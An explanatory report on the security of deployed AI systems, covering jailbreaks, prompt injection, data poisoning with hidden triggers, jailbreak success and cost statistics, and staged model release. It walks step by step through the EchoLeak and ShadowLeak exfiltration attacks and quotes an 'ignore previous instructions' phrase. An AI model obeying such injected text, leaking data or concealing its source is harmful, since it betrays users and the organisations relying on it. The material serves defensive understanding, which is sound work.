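# Security of AI systems after release: why the risks change and who is responsible

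## What counts as release, and who handles an AI system afterwards?

An AI model is a trained network, a very long set of numbers called weights that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A model is released when people outside the organisation that trained it can use it, whether access is limited to a few chosen companies or open to everyone. Before release, an attacker has to break into the developer's computers or tamper with something the developer gets from a supplier. After release, an attacker often needs only an account, or sometimes only a web page that the model will later read.

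Most people deal with a model as part of an AI system, which also includes the software, instructions, data, tools and filters around the model. Several organisations usually build and run such a system together, and each controls a different part.

### The parties to one AI system

An imaginary furniture shop wants an assistant on its website to answer questions about deliveries. The assistant runs on a model from a developer, the organisation that trains and releases the model (EU law calls it the provider). The developer gathers a huge amount of text, adjusts the model's weights until it predicts that text well, and then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Refusal training is one example of a safeguard, which is any measure meant to stop people misusing or hijacking a model. Other safeguards include filters, access limits and account bans.

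A cloud host supplies the powerful computers needed to run the weights. Some developers host their own models, and many also sell access through a large cloud company. Either way, the shop never receives the weights. Its customers' questions go over a network to the host, which sends back the answers.

A software company that makes customer-service products works between the host and the shop. It rents access to the model and writes a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation, such as "answer only questions about orders and furniture" and "be polite". It connects the model to the shop's help pages, to a tool that looks up orders and perhaps to another that pays small refunds. It may also add a classifier, a smaller automated system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful.

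The shop is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work or product. Its managers decide which customer records the assistant can open and how large a refund it can pay without staff approval. The customer who types "where is my sofa?" is the user. Some people affect the system without having a role in it, such as a stranger who posts a product review that the assistant later summarises.

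The damage an attack does depends more on the system than on the model. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) note that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous where the model has permission to write to a database. Suppose a customer gets a shop's assistant to announce that a refund is approved. If the model can only produce text, the shop may be embarrassed, but if the same model can operate the refund tool, the shop loses money. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, likewise treat the model as one software component among many. They argue that an intruder who already has access to the computers will often find an ordinary cyberattack on the AI component more practical than the mathematical attacks on models that dominate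 the academic literature.

The shop's assistant runs on a hosted model, which stays on computers controlled by its developer or a cloud company. The software company could instead have picked an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. It would then run the model on its own computers or rented ones, and the model's developer would see none of the traffic and could not take the weights back. An attacker could also download the weights and practise attacks on them in private, without limit.

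### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Two kinds of attack come up constantly once a model is in use, and people often confuse them.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Say the shop's assistant has a rule against rude language. A customer asks it for a short play in which a bad-tempered pirate reviews a wardrobe, and the pirate's lines contain the insults that the assistant would have refused to write if asked directly.

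Prompt injection works through instructions placed in material that the model reads. For example, a prankster posts a review of a wardrobe, and its last line tells any assistant summarising the page to recommend buying a penguin. When a customer asks the assistant what other buyers thought, it recommends buying a penguin.

The user who wrote the pirate is attacking the system. The customer who hears about the penguin is a victim who typed nothing unusual, so banning their account would achieve nothing.

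Definitions of prompt injection vary. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use the term for any case where a model or application treats an attacker's content as instructions, including text the attacker types in directly. They reserve "indirect prompt injection" for instructions that arrive through a document, email or web page. In their view, an attacker can use an injection to jailbreak a model, but can also use one to steal data or misuse a tool without breaking any rule about harmful content.

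### The period after release in official guidance

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set out a four-stage life cycle for AI systems in November 2023. Agencies from 16 other countries joined them in publishing it. The stages in NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* are:

1. **Secure design**, which covers the choice of model and threat modelling, the exercise of working out who might attack and how.
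2. **Secure development**, which covers suppliers, documentation and keeping track of data, models and prompts.
3. **Secure deployment**, which covers protecting the infrastructure and the model, planning for incidents, and release.
4. **Secure operation and maintenance**, which covers logging, monitoring, updates and sharing lessons with others.

Release therefore falls inside the third stage. The agencies want it to happen only after security evaluation, including red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. They also question the assumption that a system has one provider and one user, because companies increasingly build other firms' models, data and services into their own products. They say this makes it harder for end users to understand who is responsible for security.

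In April 2024 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies expanded on the last two stages in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, written for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else. It is mainly for those running such systems on their own premises or in a private cloud, so it would cover a shop running an open-weight model on its own machines. It excludes organisations that only use a system somebody else operates, such as a shop that rents a finished assistant.

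The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code of 13 principles, adds a fifth phase, secure end of life, which covers disposing of models and data. It acknowledges that international frameworks had "no consistent view" of what the AI life cycle consists of. The government then took the code to ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, which published a technical specification based on it in April 2025 and turned that into a full European standard in December. The current version, EN 304 223 V2.1.1, keeps the five phases and the 13 principles. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standard. The trade association techUK expected the British code to change to match (*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, 2026).

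ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists nine of its 13 principles under design and development, one under deployment, two under maintenance and one under end of life. This count understates how much the document covers the later phases, because some measures listed under development, such as the policy for receiving reports of flaws and the plan for handling incidents, are used mostly after release.

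ETSI's names for the parties also differ from the usual ones. Its "developers" include anyone who creates or adapts a model or system, so the software company behind the shop's assistant is a developer, as is the firm that trained the model. The shop is a "system operator". A system operator can be a deployer under the EU's AI Act, ETSI notes, and can also become a provider by changing the system, so a company's role can shift without any change in its contracts.

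Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) have since defined the "post-deployment" period in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It starts when an AI system goes into "at least partial working operation", so a trial with one customer in twenty would count. They treat this period separately because earlier tests mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and because a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions. They draw on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, whose participants included computing providers, model developers, application developers, deployers and outside evaluators.

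NIST counts post-deployment from when a system goes into use, which may be months after the release of the model it is built on. If a developer releases a model in March and the shop switches on its assistant in September, the shop's post-deployment period begins in September, but attackers have had since March to study the model. Thousands of other systems built on the same model may have gone into use in between, each starting its own post-deployment period.

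### Threats before and after release

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang sort attackers by what they can reach, from a person who can only type prompts to an insider with access to logs and model versions. The main threats in each phase are as follows.

| Threat | Usual phase | What the attacker needs | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Before release, but can recur | A way to get material into the training data | The model misbehaves when a chosen trigger appears |
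| Theft of weights | Before and after release | Access to the developer's or host's computers | The thief runs a copy without the host's filters |
| Tampered components | Before release and at each update | Control of a software package, model file or plug-in | Hostile code runs inside the system |
| Jailbreak | After release | Access to the prompt box | The model does what its safeguards should prevent |
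| Prompt injection | After release | A page, email or file that the model will read | The model follows a stranger's instructions |
| Data extraction | After release | Access and, often, many queries | Training text or private records leak |
| Misuse by account holders | After release | An account | The model helps with fraud or a cyberattack |

Poisoning is the attack that most easily spans the periods before and after release. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider the word too vague on its own, because an attacker can poison training data, the documents a system searches, its stored memory or the descriptions of its tools. Anyone who can edit the furniture shop's help pages can corrupt its assistant long after training has finished. Poisoned training data may also have no noticeable effect until later. Smith and Ingram describe a 2017 experiment in which a model trained on doctored images classified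 a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when a yellow square was stuck on it. Such a model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary testing can miss the poisoning. The British code warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

Theft of weights remains a danger as long as the weights are secret. The NSA and its partners advise organisations running a model to keep its weights in an isolated, tightly restricted store, because they are the product of the computing power, data and research that went into training. Release also makes model extraction possible, a slower method in which an attacker sends a hosted model large numbers of queries and uses the answers to build an imitation. Neither risk applies to an open-weight model, because its developer has already made the weights public.

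People can install tampered components at any time. Smith and Ingram recount that in late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package called "torchtriton" to the main public index of Python software. It had the same name as a genuine part of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. The standard installer gave priority to the public copy, which collected usernames, system settings and files from the machines where it was installed. In early 2024, more than 100 malicious models were found on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and some could run hostile code when a user loaded the file. A company that downloads such a model is at the start of building its product, though the model is already public.

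### Staged release

For the most capable models, release can take months and reach different groups on different terms. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, announced that selected outside organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview. Many of them had already been using it for several weeks. Under the programme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could use the model for defensive security work. They could access it through Anthropic or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so even this restricted release involved cloud hosts.

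Anthropic had no plans to offer Mythos Preview to the public. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in other companies' software, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Fortune (2026) reported that the company worried about a rise in large-scale, AI-driven cyberattacks. For security purposes, the model's release began weeks before the announcement, when the first partners started using it, although Anthropic called it "unreleased". By early April about 50 outside organisations had access, and a password stolen from any one of them might have let someone else use the model.

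Anthropic widened access on 2 June by inviting about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, on condition that each met its security requirements. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that opening such a model to everyone would take highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June, it released a model of the same class to the general public and described its safeguards as robust enough. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that greater confidence in the safeguards was very much the reason for the timing. The company's two statements about its safeguards are hard to reconcile unless the decisive work or test results arrived in the week between them. Outsiders had only the company's word for when the safeguards became robust enough.

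The public model was Claude Fable 5. Alongside it Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, and the two are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, classifiers watch for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and they pass these to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. By Anthropic's count this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. In Mythos 5 the company lifted some of those safeguards. One set of weights thus became two AI systems with different users and different risks. (Anthropic suspended both later in June on a US government order and has since restored them.)

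OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a similar two-tier arrangement. Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that the company vets security researchers and organisations before giving them access to models that could speed up their defensive work.

In August Anthropic also put Mythos 5 inside security products, first its own and then those of partner companies. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a customer of such a product might receive a list of suggested repairs for its code but cannot prompt the model directly, for instance to ask for an attack. The company reasoned that the riskiest behaviour comes from direct access. Removing direct access limits what a dishonest customer can try, but it does less against prompt injection, because the model still reads whatever code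 the customer submits, including code that strangers wrote. On 6 October Anthropic reorganised its programme for security professionals into three tiers of access, with the organisations already in Project Glasswing moving to one called Specialized Access.

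## Why does a safeguard that passed its tests fail against attackers later?

Before a developer releases a model to the public, its staff and often outside testers attack the safeguards to see whether they work. The testers have limited time and money, while attackers can keep trying from the day of release until the developer withdraws the model. A safeguard can therefore pass a careful test and fail a month later, even if the model hasn't changed.

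### The attacker's advantages after release

A hosted model keeps the same weights and filters between updates, so an attacker learns a little from every refusal about what the filters catch. In an adaptive attack, the attacker keeps changing approach in response to the defence until something works. Many tests instead use a fixed attack, a list of prompts written before their author saw the defence. A defence that blocks every prompt on the list may still fail against other prompts.

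Attackers can also make many attempts, because a failed prompt takes a few seconds and costs a small fee, and a program can write and send the next one. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asking a model how to make a lethal mixture. The model refuses, and they then send it thousands of automated prompts until it supplies a recipe.

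Once one person has found a jailbreak, everyone else can copy it. All customers of a hosted model use the same weights, so a prompt that works from one account will probably work from the next, and it is easy to share on a forum. Developers read the forums too, and in *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expect word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to work less well because companies block the ones that circulate widely. The idea behind a jailbreak is harder to block, and the team built most of its test attacks by adapting public ones.

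Users also far outnumber testers. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in which people attack models for prizes. One block of results in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 4,508 people who sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. If a model had 100 million users and one in 10,000 of them wanted to misuse it, it would face 10,000 attackers, more than twice as many, and with no closing date. Outsiders start quickly. Shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and the company denied that this was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. (A jailbreak report also led to the model's suspension that June, which ended on 1 July, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* records.)

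### Two calculations about rare failures

Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 gets past a safeguard. Each attempt then has a 0.999 chance of failing, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that 1,000 of them all fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, participants broke the toughest of 24 models in 0.3% of attempts and the weakest in 11.4%. At those rates, if attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking the toughest model within about 230 attempts and the weakest within six.

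If a tester sends 10,000 randomly chosen requests and sees no failures, the safeguard's true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 5%, so the tester can rule out only higher rates with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 3/n. At 0.03%, 100 million requests would produce about 30,000 failures. To be equally confident of no more than one failure in 100 million, the tester would need 300 million tests without a failure.

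Real attackers fit neither calculation. Attempts are independent only if the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. An attacker who learns from refusals has better odds on the thousandth try than on the first, so 63% is too low for them. The figure can also be much too high. If one prompt in 1,000 always works and the other 999 never do, an attacker who picks one at random and sends it 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance of success. An account ban can also lower the odds by stopping the attacker before the thousandth try.

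Attackers also differ in skill. Only 1,179 of Gray Swan's 4,508 participants broke any model, but they did so 157,308 times, an average of about 133 times each. The average success rate of 2.8% per attempt therefore describes few individual participants.

The rule of three also applies only to requests drawn from the same source as the tests. If one possible prompt in a million gets through, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of including one, but an attacker who finds such a prompt can use it for every request.

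An experiment by Timm and colleagues at the nonprofit FAR.AI shows roughly how much it helps to choose jailbreak components well. The team built jailbreaks from 67 known components. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). Against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations (6%) and 385 of the tester's (77%) met this standard. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random combinations (2%) and 231 of the tester's (46%) did. The tester had not tuned the choices to either model. Experience alone raised the success rate about 12-fold against Grok and 26-fold against Gemini.

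### Fixed tests against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how far fixed tests overstate the strength of a defence. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The researchers used automated attacks adapted to each defence and also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

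Two defences that relied on carefully worded instructions to the model let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. For a model specially trained to resist prompt injection, the figures were 2% and 96%. Attacks beat three of the four filters tested more than 90% of the time, and the most resistant one 71% of the time. Another defence depended on a hidden check. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the check and 95% with full knowledge, so secrecy helped the defender only a little. On a subset of the tasks, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

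The attackers in these experiments had advantages that an outsider might lack. Nasr and colleagues allowed them a great deal of computing power, because the aim was to learn whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. In the filter tests, the automated attacker also received the filter's confidence score, which a commercial service could keep to itself. Most of the 12 defences were research proposals tested one at a time, whereas a large developer combines several layers. The team found that adding more filters left the basic weakness in place, though it still considers filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. The results are strong evidence that a near-zero score on a fixed test means little, but weaker evidence about how well a well-funded company's whole system would hold up.

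Three commercial models went through a similar comparison in 2026. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, collected 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from hate speech to malware. The first version of the study, dated June, covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Franco added the newer Fable 5.1 some months later. An attacking model wrote the prompts without human help. Five judge models from five companies then read every apparent success, and Franco counted it as a jailbreak only if at least four of them rated the answer as harmful. The success rates were:

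| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One rewording, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Rewording and adaptive search combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Fixed templates almost never worked any more, across nearly 47,000 attempts against each of the two older models. Adaptive search succeeded 50 times as often against Opus 4.8 and more than 100 times as often against Fable 5. The gap per prompt is smaller, because an adaptive attempt can include several prompts. Still, the attacker did not have to be very persistent, since more than half of adaptive search's successes against both Fable models came at the first step.

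The rates behind these averages differ greatly by subject. Under the two types of attack tested on all three models, Fable 5 complied with 0.28% of cybersecurity requests and 21.7% of misinformation requests. Fable 5.1 complied with 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation. The average matters little to an attacker who wants help with only one subject.

Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three models and the easiest to break, so a customer who upgraded from Fable 5 and relied on the older test results would have overestimated the new model's security. The size of the decline is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. Fable 5 also scored well partly because it often returned nothing. It answered only 56% of the prompts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among the prompts each model answered, adaptive search broke Opus 4.8 on 10.1%,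 Fable 5 on 9.7% and Fable 5.1 on 12.1%. An empty reply stops the attacker, but a model that often returns nothing may also be blocking legitimate requests from honest users, which a test made up entirely of harmful requests cannot detect.

The judges saw only the answers that an automated scorer had flagged, so the true rates may be higher. But Franco did not model the filters and monitoring that companies add to their finished products, which would lower the rates.

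### How much harder the best models have become to break

The most encouraging evidence is in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. It compares how long the institute's testers took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. The earlier model took them 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort, and required a new technique.

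Progress was uneven, though. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, put the figure at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content (Davies, 2025, in *State of Jailbreaks*). By then the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

The institute's figures for 2026 are similar. Its testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. For GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's safety documentation. OpenAI dealt with the jailbreaks reported to it, and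 the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

An outsider might need more or fewer hours than that. In an earlier collaboration, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of the systems that monitor for misuse, none of which a criminal has. But in February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and computer time usually costs less than an expert's time.

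Timm and colleagues measured the difficulty in dollars. In tests completed in July 2026, they divided what they had spent on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. The average cost per jailbreak was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even with the experienced tester's combinations. For these two they used the rule of three, in effect assuming that they might have missed up to three universal jailbreaks, and estimated a minimum cost of about $14,200, some 245 times the cost for Grok 4.5. In biology, even the two weaker models withstood the random search.

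The prices depend heavily on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber field. The technical report also multiplies the price of an attempt by the number of jailbreaks the attacker must try and by the attempts needed to check each one, then adjusts for near-duplicates. This gives $206 for the same model and field if the attacker quickly discards weak candidates, and $954 if not. The ranking of the four models stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the prices are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would pay. The team did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

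A more serious limitation is that FAR.AI's tests at the end of June left out adaptive attacks, which would have been too expensive to run on this scale. The tests found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any field, yet AISI's experts had broken an earlier configuration of it in six hours. OpenAI's updates may explain part of the difference. But it is also what one would expect if the best models have become very good at stopping known attacks and are still vulnerable to people who design new ones.

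More recent results favour the defenders. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Gray Swan's benchmarks of November 2026, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse and a 2.9% chance of breaking those against biological misuse. The figures for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% and 6.2%. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, has worked on this kind of problem for a decade and was fairly pessimistic about defences until recently.

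The improvement seems to come mostly from work on the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found that differences in models' scores on a standard test of ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in their resistance to attack. Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results to more than a year of repeatedly testing and improving layered safeguards. Other developers could presumably do the same. Some have not, which looks more like a choice about spending than a technical limit.

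### Does a higher price amount to security?

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence does not offer true security, of the kind good encryption provides, if an attacker can overcome it by running a cluster of ordinary AI chips for 24 hours. A model that experts can break in a working day surely fails this strict standard too.

OpenAI's aim for GPT-5.6 is more modest. It wants to make malicious use at scale harder while still allowing everyday computer security work. The company spent more than 700,000 chip-hours, or 80 years on one chip, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, and planned to continue the search after release. Very few attackers could run a search that large. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak that the developer missed, so the developer has to find a large share of them.

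How hard a safeguard must be to bypass depends on who is attacking it. A person acting on impulse will often give up after a few refusals, and almost any competent safeguard will stop them.

A fraud ring will compare the cost of finding a jailbreak with what it can earn from it. If a jailbreak costs $14,200 to find and brings in $2,000 a week, the ring needs just over seven weeks to recover its money. It will lose money if the developer fixes the jailbreak in the second week, but make a large profit if the fix takes six months. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. If so, how quickly they learn of it matters as much as the initial cost.

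A group planning an attack with a chemical weapon is much harder to deter. It needs the jailbreak to work only until it gets its answers, and $14,200 is not a large sum for an organised group. A lack of skill may hold it back more than a lack of money, since the UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer than its own experts did. No published price comes close to deterring a government's intelligence service, which has both skill and money.

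Attackers can also share the cost. If a thousand people split $14,200, each pays $14.20. But the more people use a jailbreak, the sooner the developer is likely to notice it, so a group has to choose between splitting the cost more widely and keeping the jailbreak to itself so that it may last longer.

The price of breaking one model also matters less if another can do the same job. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* mainly argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so everyone's security depends heavily on the least secure model available. If Grok 4.5 and Fable 5 could both answer a particular question about explosives, the price that mattered in July was the lower one, $58, however much Anthropic had spent on its safeguards. Strong safeguards on one model therefore protect mainly against misuse that less secure models cannot yet support.

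The protection a safeguard gives is temporary because other developers catch up. The UK AI Security Institute argues for strong safeguards because they delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving defenders time to prepare, for instance by repairing software that a new model could attack. The institute estimated that, as of December 2025, the best closed models were four to eight months ahead of open-weight ones. Since anyone can cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, a safeguard on a hosted model might delay access to a dangerous ability by about that long, even if nobody ever breaks it.

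## How do changes to the system and its surroundings open new flaws?

A company can make its AI system less secure without changing the model, because most of what an attacker can steal or misuse lies in the data and tools around it. Suppose the furniture shop launches its assistant in September with access only to its delivery pages. By December, staff have let the assistant read incoming email, added suppliers' catalogues to the documents it searches, rewritten its instructions and linked it to another assistant in the warehouse. The model is the same one the shop tested in September, but that test covered none of the routes these changes opened to attackers.

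Most of these changes matter because of prompt injection. Attackers can hide instructions in new sources of text that the system reads, and those instructions can do more as the system gains permissions.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

When a customer asks the shop's assistant what other buyers thought of a wardrobe, the software around the model combines the system prompt, the customer's question and the reviews it has found, in that order, into a single text. It then splits the text into short chunks called tokens. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the end and repeats this until the answer is complete.

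Nothing in that calculation ensures that the model follows only the instructions in the system prompt. Training has made the model likely to follow instructions in the text it is given, and that text includes a review ending "recommend buying a penguin". The shop can put labels around the reviews and add a rule that labelled text is only information. But the labels and the rule are also tokens, so they only make the model less likely to follow the review, and an attacker can look for wording that makes it more likely again.

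In December 2025 David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why an older, similar-looking problem was easier to solve. Websites use a language called SQL to send commands to their databases. If a careless website pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a command, a visitor who types SQL into the surname box can make the database run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the surname separately, so the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a surname.

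Current language models have no such separate channel. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The usual defences are to detect suspicious text, train models to prioritise genuine instructions and mark which text is data. All try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. The tests by Nasr and colleagues support this view, since adaptive attacks nearly always beat even a model specially trained to resist injection. Lists of forbidden phrases do worse still, because an attacker can reword "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways.

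The argument applies to current models, and a future design might keep the two kinds of text apart. Until then, David C recommends thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has permission to do something and is tricked into doing it for someone who does not. Engineers can usually repair an ordinary program with this flaw, but with a model they have to assume that some tricks will work and limit the damage those can do.

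SQL injection also shows how long such a problem can last. Security researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when websites everywhere depended on databases and few protected them. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave of attacks as companies build models into most of their software.

### EchoLeak, a leak through an email

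Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other office programs. In January 2025 researchers at the company Aim Security found a flaw in it, which they named EchoLeak and which has the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Copilot could read an employee's email and any file the employee could open, but it could not send email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how an outsider could still get data out:

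1. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like normal business. Its instructions read like a request to the employee, so Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection misses them. One line asks that the answer leave out any reference to the email, supposedly for compliance reasons.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about a project. Copilot's search finds the attacker's email along with internal files and puts them all into one prompt.
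3. Copilot follows the email's instructions and includes in its answer a web address on the attacker's server, with confidential details attached to the end. Microsoft's filter removes links in the usual format but misses a variant that puts the address on a separate line.
4. A link still needs a click, so the instructions make Copilot present the address as an image, which the employee's program tries to load automatically.
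5. The program loads images only from approved sites. One of these, a Microsoft Teams service, will fetch any address it receives. It contacts the attacker's server, and the attacker reads the confidential details in the server's log.

The employee would have seen what looked like a broken image. Three separate safeguards failed, and the attacker never had an account with the company or with Copilot.

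Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public, and customers did not have to do anything. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the attack against a real company. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that such a leak was possible in a widely used product, but not of how often criminals manage one. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, but the US government's vulnerability database lists it as 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

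Copilot had leaked data in a similar way before. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw discovered in February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link that the user then had to click. Microsoft fixed it in July 2024, but six months later Aim Security had a version that needed no click. The first fix had blocked one way of sending data out, but Copilot still read strangers' emails and private files in the same prompt.

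Other companies' products had the same combination. In June 2025, researchers reported a flaw called ShadowLeak in ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that can search the web and, if the user allows it, a Gmail inbox. Invisible text in an email could make the tool look up private messages and leak their contents by including them in a web address it visited. The visit came from OpenAI's servers, so it might never appear in the records of the user's browser or employer. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, and there is no public evidence of victims.

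### How permissions change the damage

Suppose the furniture shop gives its staff an assistant that reads customers' emails. At first it has read-only access, but the shop later lets it send emails and then pay refunds. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them.

| Access | What one successful injection can do | What can limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Reads emails and orders, and shows answers to staff | Mislead an employee about what a customer is owed, or leak records if the screen loads outside images | Blocking outside links and images |
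| Also sends email | Send the customer list to a stranger, or ask customers for card details from the shop's real address | A fixed list of recipients, or staff approval of each message |
| Also pays refunds | Pay money to the attacker, again and again if there is no cap | A cap on each refund and on the daily total, paid only to the card used for the order |

Suppose the attacker sends 5,000 such emails and five of them work. If the assistant has read-only access and outside images are blocked, the shop gets five misleading summaries. Once the assistant can send email, a single success could expose all 40,000 customers on the shop's list, and the shop can't undo the leak. If the assistant can also pay refunds of up to £50, and each successful email triggers one, the shop loses up to £250 more. Adding email does more harm than adding payments because the shop capped the payments but not the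 email. Without the cap on refunds, one success might empty the shop's account.

A tool can also give a model more power than its name suggests. Smith and Ingram describe a 2023 flaw in LangChain, a popular toolkit for connecting models to other software. Its component for solving maths problems passed the model's output to a function that runs Python code. Anyone who could influence the output could therefore run any program they chose, which in effect gave them a way to take over the machine.

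A model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. This rule came from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which David C quotes with approval. Under it, when the shop's assistant reads an email from a stranger, it could look up that stranger's order but not the customer list. Ordinary software would enforce the limit, so clever wording could not bypass it.

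The rule is hard to follow because companies often buy assistants to act on what strangers write. A shop that wants automatic refunds for broken chairs cannot follow it strictly, because a complaint has to trigger a payment. The shop can ask an employee to approve each refund, but an employee who approves 200 a day may stop reading them. David C accepts that some risk will remain and advises companies that cannot tolerate it not to use a model at all.

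### How broad access has become

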